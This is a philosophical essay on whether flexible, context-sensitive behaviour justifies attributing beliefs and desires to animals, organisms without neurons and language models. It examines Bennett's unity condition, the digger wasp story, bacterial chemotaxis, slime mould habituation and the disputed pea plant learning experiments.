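# Does context-sensitive behaviour in learned systems justify attributing beliefs and desires to them?

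## Why flexible behaviour is taken as a sign of belief and desire

Beliefs and desires are the states people most often cite to explain what somebody did. A belief represents how things are. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe it as the attitude of regarding something as true. A desire represents an outcome as something to bring about. For example, a man goes to the fridge because he wants milk and thinks there is some in it. People also explain the behaviour of animals, and increasingly machines, in this way, usually because that behaviour is flexible. Behaviour is fixed when a given stimulus produces the same response whatever else is the case, and flexible when the response also depends on other things, such as the surroundings, past events or the current value of the outcome. People don't explain a knee-jerk reflex by what the person wants, but they do explain a dog's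 behaviour that way when it finds the front door shut and goes round to the back.

Engineers now build systems that become flexible through training. A large language model takes in text and produces more text using weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. Its answer to a question depends on the rest of the text it is given. Whether this context-sensitivity is a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the model depends on how good the inference from flexibility was in the first place. (Whether the model is conscious is a separate question.) Philosophers developed much of that inference with animals in mind.

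### Belief and desire explain action only as a pair

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Jonathan Bennett (1990) asked what entitles students of animal behaviour to infer what a creature thinks from what it does. He started from the idea that belief, desire and behaviour are linked, in that a thinking creature does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. Neither a belief nor a desire affects behaviour without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and want to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet may also expect rain but leave the umbrella at home.

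Behaviour shows what a creature thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. Bennett illustrated the problem with what he called the libertine procedure, which is to take one piece of behaviour, attribute any belief and desire that would together have produced it, and move on to the next piece. An animal that climbs a tree might have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or it might have wanted food and thought the treetop was edible. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but neither predicts anything, because the procedure doesn't connect what the animal thinks and wants now with what it thinks and wants later. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) added the example of an animal that screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle drop dead. That explanation is absurd, but the relation between belief,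 desire and behaviour doesn't by itself give us a principled reason to reject it.

Bennett's remedy was to limit which beliefs and desires an observer can attribute to an animal. The observer can develop a theory of what the animal is likely to believe, given its surroundings and sense organs. They can also assume that its desires stay much the same or change for visible reasons, as when an animal stops wanting food because it has just gorged. The theory then links sensory input, belief, desire and behaviour, and has to predict what the animal does next. Bennett accepted that two somewhat different accounts may fit the evidence equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. But he held that observers can still attribute beliefs and desires if they have many episodes to work from, though a single episode can't be interpreted.

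### The unity condition

Even a careful attribution of this kind might be unnecessary. Every movement an animal makes presumably has a physical explanation that goes deeper and can be more precise, and it is not obvious why anyone should prefer to explain the movement by beliefs. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argued that explanations by belief and desire group together episodes that no physical explanation would group. He set aside the Cartesian answer that some movements have no physical explanation, and he thought it would be disappointing if our ignorance of the chemistry were the only defence of belief and desire.

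He made this a requirement and called it the unity condition. A system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both parts:

- A single account by belief and desire covers the class. There is a goal G such that, on each occasion, the system acted as it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

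Bennett calls a generalisation about behaviour mechanistic when all the inputs belong to one sensory kind and all the outputs to one motor kind, or to kinds that differ only in the settings of a few parameters. "Whenever this smell arrives, the jaws close" is mechanistic. "Whenever the animal has evidence that some movement would get it food, it makes that movement" is not, because the inputs share only what they are evidence for, and the outputs share only what they are likely to lead to. When both sorts of generalisation fit the same episodes, the mechanistic one takes precedence. Whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on how the animal senses them, not on how an observer would group them. If a creature appears to recognise fear in others by a dozen signs but is in fact detecting one smell, its inputs are all of one kind.

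A thermostat fails the condition. Its switch closes whenever the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule covers every episode that could be explained by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 68 degrees and closes the switch because it thinks this will warm the room, and the rule does not mention 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concluded that the explanation by belief and desire is false here, even if it is useful for teaching philosophy.

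Bennett's chameleon is harder to judge. It flicks its tongue at a fly, and the direction of the flick changes with the fly's position, so the behaviour does depend on circumstances. But suppose one simple causal link runs from the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement, and from the fly's location to the tongue's direction. Bennett expected thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop attributing beliefs to the chameleon. If he is right, however finely a response varies with the situation, it is no sign of belief if one mechanism with a few adjustable settings produces all the variation.

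An animal may get food in many ways. It runs, climbs, digs, swims, leaps or keeps still, using different muscles or the same ones differently, in response to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. By contrast, a water creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, so that one rule covers everything it does about food. The only thing that unites the occasions when the first animal acts is that it could do something to get food, or that the situation resembled one in which it could. Bennett included resemblance to allow for mistakes, since a creature with beliefs must be able to have false ones. Knowing what unites these occasions also lets us predict something that no description of the first animal's muscles would, namely that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

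Bennett defended such predictions by imagining two forecasters who watch an animal in danger from a predator. One reasons from the animal's beliefs and desires, and the other from detailed knowledge of its brain. If the second forecaster is slightly imperfect, each can predict something that the other cannot. The first can predict that the animal will do something to improve its chances, but may not know whether it will climb, swim or lie still. The second can predict that it will head for the tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will get there or hold on tightly enough to be safe.

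Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would deny beliefs to a creature merely because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that a creature with only one movement can still satisfy the condition if many kinds of clue prompt that movement. If only one kind of stimulus prompts it, the movement looks like a reflex, and he thought his theory should treat it as one. His example was an animal that gives a particular cry whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle, filling at least one per cent of its visual field. A stimulus-response rule covers that behaviour, but an experimenter might then find dozens of other stimuli that also bring on the cry. If these stimuli share no hidden trigger, such as a high-pitched sound, and have in common only that each gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby, then the observer may say that the animal believes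 there is a predator nearby. The same reasoning identifies the content of the belief, because nothing simpler than "there is a predator nearby" covers all the occasions.

Many researchers would reach similar verdicts by a rule of economy, often called Lloyd Morgan's canon, which tells them to choose the explanation that credits the animal with less mental complexity. Bennett had accepted the rule for years, but by 1991 he no longer thought it rested on any deep truth. Rival explanations usually predict different behaviour in some situation, so researchers should find or arrange one where the predictions differ. Until someone has done that, the rule is reasonable advice because most minds on this planet happen to be simple, though it might be bad advice about chimpanzees or small children.

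The condition does not depend on what the system is made of. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wrote that it has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts and concerns only how complex their behaviour is, and in what way. He also held that two mechanisms can share most of their matter. A language model that produces all its answers with one set of weights may therefore still have more than one mechanism, unlike a thermostat. The condition gives no clear method for counting the mechanisms in such a network.

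Bennett offered the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and he noted that a bundle of mechanisms might all serve one goal by accident. He compared them with Joe, who hates about forty cities for forty separate reasons. By coincidence, these are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The pattern is real, but it gives no reason to expect Joe to hate the next such city he encounters. It must therefore be no accident that the mechanisms serve the goal. Evolution can ensure this, as can a designer or the ability to learn, which Bennett called educability. An animal that drops methods that fail and keeps those that work is likely to pursue its goal in ways that nobody has yet seen it use. Machine training, which keeps the adjustments that improve performance at some task, seems to fit the same pattern, at least where we can say what the training selected for. Bennett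 also suspected that belief places some constraint on how inputs lead to outputs inside the system, perhaps that mechanisms serving the same goal should tend to overlap physically, but he did not try to settle the question.

### Five things that "flexible" can mean

The animal that can reach food by many routes is flexible in several ways at once. "Flexible" covers at least five properties, and a system may have some without the others.

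- Sensitivity to the situation: the response to a stimulus changes with the surroundings. The stock example of an animal that seems to lack it is a digger wasp that repeats a step of its routine each time an experimenter interferes.
- Sensitivity to past experience: the same stimulus in the same surroundings now gets a different response because of something that happened earlier. Educability is a demanding form of this, in which the results of earlier actions make the difference.
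- Sensitivity to the current value of an outcome: the system stops doing what leads to a result that it no longer wants. Psychologists test for this by outcome devaluation, which means spoiling a reward after an animal has learned to work for it.
- Recombination: the system puts together pieces of information that it acquired separately, and acts on a conclusion that none of them would support alone.
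- Stability under irrelevant change: the response stays the same when only details that have no bearing on the matter change, such as the wording of a question.

Stability is on the list of kinds of flexibility because the cry of Bennett's alarm-caller has to track the evidence of a predator even when the sights, sounds and smells that carry that evidence change. A system whose answers changed with every trivial alteration would be extremely context-sensitive, but no belief would explain its behaviour. The cases in the following sections test these properties one by one.

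### What flexibility would show, on three theories of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and how much a passed test proves depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. He behaves normally in every way by human standards, but nobody knows what is going on inside his head.

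Interpretationists hold that we can attribute a belief to someone, such as the belief that a field goal is worth three points, without examining what is inside them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out a method of prediction called the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For Dennett, any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On this view, flexible behaviour that the method captures constitutes belief.

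Dennett limited what counts as having beliefs by requiring that the attribution yield predictions we did not already have. We could say that a lectern stays still because it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this predicts nothing new, so the lectern does not qualify. He also thought that beliefs exist even for observers who know enough physics to predict behaviour without them. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss something real if they failed to see that indefinitely many other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

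Dennett did count the thermostat as a believer, at the very bottom of the scale. Its states represent almost nothing, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had an eye that could pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would be about heat in a fuller sense. He saw no point in this progression at which belief begins. Bennett, who counted himself an ally, replied that belief can be a matter of degree and some things can still have none, and that the unity condition places thermostats among them. The disagreement matters less for complicated systems, where both men looked to the pattern in the behaviour.

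Representationalists require more for belief than a pattern of behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Jerry Fodor's early work defended the existence of internal mental states with causal powers. He held that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that reasoning and planning can use, and he took these representations to be sentences in a language of thought. Fred Dretske thought of them as states of inner systems whose function is to track features of the world, and he required that the creature acquire some of those systems through learning. On either view, Rudolfo's behaviour is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, that he has beliefs, but what we found inside his head could outweigh it.

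Recombination is especially good evidence of this sort. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. This is easy to understand if thoughts have parts that can change places. The parts need not be like words, since the symbols on a map can change places too. Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, because nobody had yet described a plausible alternative in any detail. But he insisted that this claim about the brain was separate, and that the pattern in behaviour would be real even if nothing in the brain matched it. Some philosophers have since argued that networks of adjustable connections can hold representations with no sentence-like structure.

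Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Older versions of the view tried to list the outward behaviour that goes with each belief. They failed because behaviour also depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining may not take an umbrella if they don't mind getting wet. Eric Schwitzgebel's version lets the list mention those other states. It also adds dispositions that need not show, such as drawing a conclusion privately or feeling surprise when the belief turns out to be false. On this version, flexible behaviour is part of what belief is, and Rudolfo certainly behaves flexibly. Whether he has the other dispositions depends on what he infers and feels, so whether he is conscious bears on whether he has beliefs.

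Schwitzgebel sees it as an advantage of dispositionalism that it can handle in-between cases, in which a subject has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes to dispositionalism do not rescue it. If Schwitzgebel is right, though, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a machine has a given belief when it passes some tests of flexibility and fails others, and it would be more accurate to report which of the dispositions it has.

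## The digger wasp that repeats itself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes down alone as if to check that all is well, then comes up and drags it in. In a 1963 book on the brain, the engineer Dean Wooldridge described what happens if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below. The wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes down to check again. If the experimenter moves it again, she checks again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in.

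Wooldridge compared the routine to subroutines in a computer's memory, which run whenever certain inputs appear. Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story for thirty years, at first as an example of a mechanistic explanation that does without beliefs, and later to describe the fear, in discussions of free will, that humans may be sphexish too, but less obviously. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that many other philosophers and computer scientists had repeated it as fact. One of them, Peter Carruthers, concluded that the wasp seems to have no conception of her routine's goal and no beliefs about what each step contributes to it.

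These verdicts rest on the wasp's second look into the burrow. If she goes down because she wants a safe burrow and doesn't know whether this one is safe, she should skip the second look, since she has already checked and moving the cricket does nothing to the burrow. She goes down anyway, so the sight of the cricket on the threshold must send her, and presumably the same sight sent her down the first time, when she seemed to be taking care. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on insect behaviour, gives a rule of this kind for the last step, in which only the sight of prey within reach of the entrance makes the wasp pull it in. If a few such rules cover the whole routine, it gives us no reason to attribute beliefs to her under Bennett's unity condition.

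The wasp responds to her surroundings during the test. When the cricket is missing, she looks for it, finds it and brings it back. But each time she reaches the threshold she faces the same scene, and the only difference is that she has already looked inside. The test therefore mainly measures whether her past experience affects what she does.

### What Fabre and his successors found

Wooldridge named no source for the story, but his references include *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, and Keijzer found nearly the same account there. The book credited the experiment to Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who published it in 1879. It then immediately reported that an American *Sphex* had dragged her prey into the burrow after it had been moved away several times. Wooldridge left out Fabre's name and the American wasp. Many of his readers worked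 on computers or brains and knew little about insects, so they were unlikely to check.

Fabre got his forty repetitions from one wasp, and the other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. (These wasps live alone but dig their burrows close together.) In a colony some distance away, after he had moved the cricket away two or three times, a wasp seized it by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, at another place, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were the majority and the others were exceptions. He didn't explain why, but the conclusion suited his belief that God had created each species along with its behaviour.

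George and Elizabeth Peckham, the entomologists who tested the American wasp, were Darwinians and had found variation in almost everything that wasps did. In *Wasps*, they describe first letting her bring in one grasshopper undisturbed, to establish her normal routine. The next day they moved her prey four times, and the fifth time she took it by the head and backed into the nest with it. A day later she again changed her routine after four removals, this time going in head first. On the last day she changed it only after seven. The Peckhams could see no explanation except that her intelligence had led her to adapt. However, if she had learned that the check was unnecessary, we would expect her to give it up sooner each time, not later as she did on the last day. One wasp tested three times can show that the routine isn't completely fixed, but not much more.

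Later zoologists marked individual wasps and kept systematic records. Around 1940 Gerard Baerends worked with *Ammophila adriaansei*, a related digger wasp that hunts caterpillars. He could make a wasp repeat the visit up to twenty times. Eventually she stopped going down, let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round, and dragged it in. Baerends explained this with a hierarchy of internal states, each allowing some actions and ruling out others. The state for drawing in a caterpillar is low in the hierarchy and allows few actions, but the wasp can still switch between them.

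Walter Teschner (1959) confirmed the maximum of twenty for that species, but in another, *Ammophila sabulosa*, he never got more than three or four repetitions. He also tested a single wasp of a different genus. She repeated the visit fifteen times and then came up so fast that she grabbed the caterpillar before he could move it.

### Brockmann's thirty-one wasps

Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic version of the test as part of a five-year study published in 1985. She used the great golden digger, the same species as the Peckhams' wasp. According to Keijzer, she marked out sixteen positions around the burrow entrance, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in four directions. One was where the wasp had left the prey. While the wasp was below, Brockmann moved the prey to one of the other fifteen positions, working through all fifteen in random order. She then returned the prey to its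 original position.

Of the 31 wasps:

- 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times.
- 10 broke the loop by drawing the prey in from one of the displaced positions.
- 5 gave up looking for the missing prey.
- 4 did not finish for other reasons.

When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

These numbers support neither the claim that every *Sphex* is trapped by the test nor the opposite claim. The twelve wasps that went through the whole procedure outnumbered those that broke out, and they always drew the prey in once it lay in its usual place. The position of the prey seems to have controlled their next step even after fifteen interruptions, much as the simple rule predicts. The test stopped at fifteen, so we don't know whether they would have stopped at sixteen or gone on to forty. The five that gave up did change their behaviour, but abandoning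 a cricket they had already caught and carried home isn't obviously clever.

### Why a wasp might go down again

Brockmann concluded that the repetition, in which the wasp puts its prey back in position and re-enters the nest, was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes up, so the situation doesn't arise only in experiments. Teschner had noticed that caterpillars often slide away from the entrance by themselves on sandy slopes.

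Teschner suggested that some of his wasps also used the supposed inspection to turn round. They entered the burrow head first, turned inside and came out head first, ready to seize the prey and back in with it. To pass the test, such a wasp has to learn a new movement, turning at the tunnel entrance instead. The Peckhams' wasp also turned round underground, but nobody knows whether Fabre's did.

The burrow may also have changed since the last visit. Parasites are a regular danger. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, great golden diggers may share a nest and will fight if they meet inside it, so a wasp carrying prey takes a risk if she enters without looking. Even the moved cricket could be a reason to look again. If someone left their shopping on the doorstep while they checked that the house was empty, then found the bags halfway down the path, they might well check the house again. They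 would probably not check forty times, but looking inside takes the wasp very little effort, and losing the nest would be a serious setback.

This weakens the argument from the story, which rests on the assumption that a wasp with beliefs would skip the second visit. But it does not show that the wasp has beliefs. Natural selection could have produced a simple rule such as "never pull prey in without having just been below", and the rule would work whether or not the wasp represented parasites, rivals or stuck crickets. Brockmann explains why wasps with this routine leave more offspring, but not what makes an individual wasp go down.

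### One routine among many

Disturbing a routine is still a good way to find out whether it is fixed. When nothing goes wrong, a wasp following a chain of triggers and a wasp working towards a goal may make the same movements, so an observer has to interrupt them to tell them apart. The mistake was to judge the whole animal from one interruption of one routine.

The wasp species that repeated its visit up to twenty times in Baerends's work also looks after several nests at once, each with a larva at a different stage. Before bringing more caterpillars to a nest, the mother visits it without prey. Baerends replaced natural burrows with plaster ones that he could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The mothers adjusted how much food they brought to what they had found on that visit, and the effect lasted for the rest of the day and even into the next. A wasp that seems to ignore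 what she found a minute ago can therefore still act on what she found on a different visit many hours earlier.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested this kind of inspection in *Ammophila pubescens*. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at set points in the nesting cycle. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Just afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took one. The researchers concluded that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns in the burrow. However, they did not vary the burrow's contents, so the visit itself might switch the wasp into a state in which she accepts prey. Baerends did vary the contents, using plaster nests, so his experiments are better evidence on this point.

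Wasps can also keep track of a lot of information in the wild. In 2025 the University of Exeter reported that Jeremy Field's team had found that digger wasps can remember the locations of up to nine of their own nests, in bare sand full of other females' burrows. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. The wasps fed their young in order of age and changed the order if one died. When the researchers swapped a caterpillar for a larger one while a mother was preparing her burrow, she waited longer before bringing that larva more food. Field does not yet know how the wasps do this.

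A different choice of routine could just as easily make a wasp look foolish. Peckham and Peckham watched a spider-hunting wasp with a spider small enough to lift. Her kind normally walk backwards because they drag heavy prey. She didn't need to, but she kept trying to walk backwards while also turning to go forwards, and she went slowly in circles across the sand. A researcher who saw only this would form a very different opinion of wasps from one who saw only Field's nests. The same caution applies when a language model fails after a small change to the wording of a question.

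Keijzer suggested that the story persists partly because of how people recognise agents. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which moving shapes that normally looked alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. Fabre's wasp may suddenly strike readers as a machine because she seems to be completely under the experimenter's control. If so, the impression comes from that control and is poor evidence about the wasp. In a later talk, Keijzer reported that people now tell the story more critically, as an example of how researchers underestimated insects.

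### What breaking the loop would show

The wasps that broke out of the loop are weaker evidence of thought than the Peckhams supposed. A device that counted its visits and stopped after five would also break the loop, without any information about the burrow. The Peckhams' wasp changed after four, four and seven removals, which doesn't fit a fixed count, but a tendency to go down that weakened with each visit and recovered overnight could produce similar numbers.

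Chance could explain much of Brockmann's result too. Nine wasps gave up or did not finish. If each of the other 22 had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit every time the prey moved, whatever had happened before, the probability of making all fifteen visits would be 0.96 to the power of 15, or about 54 per cent. About twelve of the 22 would then make every visit, which is the number Brockmann found. The other ten or so would skip a visit without having learned anything from earlier ones. The totals therefore can't rule out random behaviour, though the calculation doesn't show that real wasps behave randomly.

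Better evidence would come from what the wasp does instead, and when. Teschner watched wasp 91 bring a caterpillar up to a nest on a steep slope. Six times the wasp failed to grab it quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. She replaced a method that had failed with one that solved the problem, which is closer to what Bennett required than leaving out a step, although a single episode could also be a lucky movement.

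An experimenter could also wait until a wasp had stopped making the extra visits and then give her a reason to doubt the burrow was safe, for example by letting another insect crawl in while she watched. If she had stopped because she believed the burrow was empty, she should go back and look, but she would not if she had stopped because an internal counter had reached its limit.

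## Bacteria, slime moulds and plants that adjust to their surroundings

A wasp that stopped checking her burrow after a fixed number of visits would need only a very simple record of what she had done. Organisms without neurons keep records of this kind. A bacterium swims differently depending on what it encountered a few seconds ago, and a slime mould crosses a bitter chemical faster if it has crossed it on previous days. Some biologists and philosophers call such behaviour cognitive. It is a good test of whether flexibility justifies attributing beliefs because, in the best-studied cases, researchers know almost exactly what causes it.

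### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by turning several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, a movement called a run. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. In a uniform solution, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

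The bacterium can't steer towards food. Instead, it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, has been rising. Runs that happen to go up the gradient therefore last longer than the others, and over many runs the cell drifts upwards. Movement of this sort in response to chemicals is known as chemotaxis. It depends on a comparison between the present and the recent past, which works as follows:

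1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind aspartate from the water outside. Empty receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active, and binding makes it less active.
2. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. In this form CheY drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. More aspartate therefore means less phosphate on CheY and fewer tumbles. This takes a fraction of a second.
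3. Another enzyme slowly adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and these make CheA more active again. A further enzyme removes the tags, and it works faster when CheA is active. Over seconds or minutes, the two enzymes bring CheA back to its usual activity even if the aspartate stays high.

A simplified model shows why the slow step matters. Let *s* stand for the effect of the aspartate now on the receptors, *m* for the effect of the methyl groups, and *A* for the activity of CheA. *A*₀ is the usual activity, and *τ* is roughly how long the methyl groups take to catch up:

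*A* = *A*₀ + *m* − *s*

d*m*/d*t* = (*s* − *m*)/*τ*

The second equation makes *m* a delayed copy of *s*, so *m* − *s* compares the recent past with the present. Suppose three bacteria are in a solution where *s* is 5. The first has been there for a long time, so its *m* is also 5 and it tumbles at the usual rate. The second has just come from a place where *s* was 3. Its *m* is still close to 3, so its CheA is less active than usual and it keeps running. The third has just come from a place where *s* was 7, and it soon tumbles. The three respond differently to the same concentration because of where they have been. Real receptors are not linear, but the comparison works the same way.

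Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the effect in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a uniform solution with a higher concentration of an attractant. Although there was no gradient to detect, the cells swam without tumbling for a while before returning to normal. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Matthew Sims cites the experiment as evidence that bacteria have a simple form of memory.

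By the definitions used so far, this behaviour is flexible. The response to a given concentration depends on past experience, which nobody showed for the wasps that kept going back into their burrows. But the bacterium clearly fails Bennett's unity condition. Its roughly five types of receptor respond to different stimuli but all act on CheA, and its only response is to tumble more or less often. One mechanistic rule with a built-in delay therefore covers everything we might explain by saying that the bacterium wants aspartate and thinks there is more ahead. The causal account counts against attributing beliefs here because it is so short and leaves nothing for a belief to explain.

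### A slime mould that gets used to quinine

The bacterium's record lasts for minutes at most, but *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that lives in forest litter, can keep one for days. It is a single cell with many nuclei and can spread over several square metres. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) tested whether it can habituate, or respond less and less to a repeated stimulus that turns out not to matter.

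Every day for five days, researchers gave each slime mould a fresh patch of food at the far end of a short bridge of agar jelly. The bridge was plain for 200 slime moulds, contained quinine for another 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Slime moulds avoid both substances, but the doses were too low to harm them.

On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge entered it after about an hour and crossed it in about another hour. Those with quinine on the bridge waited two and a half hours before entering and then took four hours to cross, in a very narrow strand. By the end of training they crossed twice as fast. The caffeine group crossed at normal speed from the start but waited almost five hours before entering, and this delay got shorter from day to day.

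Tiredness or dulled senses could have caused the same decline. To test this, the researchers gave some of the trained slime moulds the other repellent on the sixth day, and they reacted as strongly as slime moulds that had never been exposed to a repellent. All the slime moulds then had two days of plain bridges. On the ninth day, the quinine group reacted to quinine much as it had on the first day, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered its avoidance of caffeine. These results are good evidence of habituation. Boisseau and colleagues pointed out that some claims about learning in bacteria concern populations that evolved a response over many generations. The slime mould experiment avoids this problem because the same individuals changed within days.

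The record seems to be partly the repellent itself. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, found that slime moulds take up salt, another repellent, while they habituate to it. When the researchers made untrained slime moulds absorb salt for two hours, the slime moulds behaved as if they had habituated. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, showed that a habituated slime mould can pass on its reduced response by fusing with one that has never met the repellent, if they stay fused for long enough. The response transfers even when most of the slime moulds that fuse are untrained. This would be a strange way to pass on a belief, but we would expect it if the record is a substance inside the cell. A 2023 study, *Relation between learning process and morphology of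 transport tube network*, repeated the quinine result and found that the tubes inside the slime mould changed from a branching tree to a mesh as training went on. The researchers suspect that the memory also depends partly on this network.

Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, have since reproduced the quinine results with three equations. In one, the speed of the slime mould's tip is proportional to the difference between the fluid pressure at the rear, which pushes the tip forward, and the pressure at the front, which pushes it back. The other two describe how these pressures change. Quinine alters the chemistry at the front, and diffusion gradually carries the effect to the rear. Each day's crossing starts with the pressures left over from the previous day, so earlier encounters with quinine affect later speeds.

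The model reproduces three results: crossing quinine becomes faster with repetition, the slowness returns after two plain days, and training doesn't change how fast the slime mould crosses plain agar. The fit is rough, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours for crossings that take between one and four hours. The equations also have only one switch, for whether the slime mould detects a repellent, so they don't explain why a slime mould that is used to quinine still avoids caffeine. Even so, they show that a few quantities affecting one another can produce much of what we call learning. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, also from 2026, pursues a similar idea with minimal genetic circuits for habituation and its opposite, sensitisation.

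### Pea plants and the fan

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) claimed in *Learning by Association in Plants* that garden peas are capable of associative learning, a more demanding kind of learning. Pavlov studied it in dogs. A neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it has regularly accompanied something that matters to the animal. For the peas, the neutral stimulus was moving air, and it was paired with light.

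The researchers grew each seedling in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. In three sessions a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm and a blue light came on for an hour. The light was in the same arm as the fan for one group and in the opposite arm for the other. The arm with the light kept changing, so only the fan indicated where the light would be. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the connection would grow away from the arm where the light had last been. The other 19 seedlings got neither the fan nor the light.

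All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Of the 26 tested with the fan, 17 grew into the opposite arm (62 per cent of one group and 69 per cent of the other). The effect appeared again in a second experiment, but only in seedlings trained during the daytime phase of their temperature cycle.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, stress that we should compare these figures with a pea's natural tendency to grow towards the last light, not with a random choice. That is fair, but the fan might simply have disrupted the response to light, so that the seedlings grew into either arm at random. In that case, 17 or more of the 26 would grow away from the last light about 8 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule this explanation out. An earlier pilot showed that the fan neither attracts nor repels peas, but the pilot had lights on both arms,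 so it couldn't show whether the fan interferes with growth towards a light on one side.

*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment with more plants and an observer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. The four main groups began with 320 plants, but many grew too fast or too slowly to use, which left 203. Plants that got the fan did not differ significantly from undisturbed plants, whether they had trained with the fan and light together (p = 0.335) or apart (p = 0.387). But the undisturbed plants also behaved unexpectedly, with only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last appeared.

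Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), who ran the original study, argued in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that plants can't learn that a fan predicts light if the light has no reliable effect on them. They suspected that stray light had leaked between Markel's closely spaced tubes. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) accepted that his plants' weak response to light had made learning harder to detect, and that his set-up had more background light than the original. He thought the background light was too weak to explain his failure to find learning, since the lamp inside each tube supplied most of its light. He was also surprised that an hour of light from one side had determined the growth of every undisturbed plant in the original study, when earlier hours of light had come from the other side.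 In another species, seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour.

Markel's experiment therefore doesn't show that peas can't learn by association, and he says so. But 17 seedlings are too few to support a theory of plant minds. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that none of the positive results on associative learning in plants had been replicated. The evidence for habituation in plants is better. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe an experiment in which *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed, stopped folding them after repeated harmless drops of 15 centimetres. The effect lasted for up to 28 days.

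### What should count as cognition

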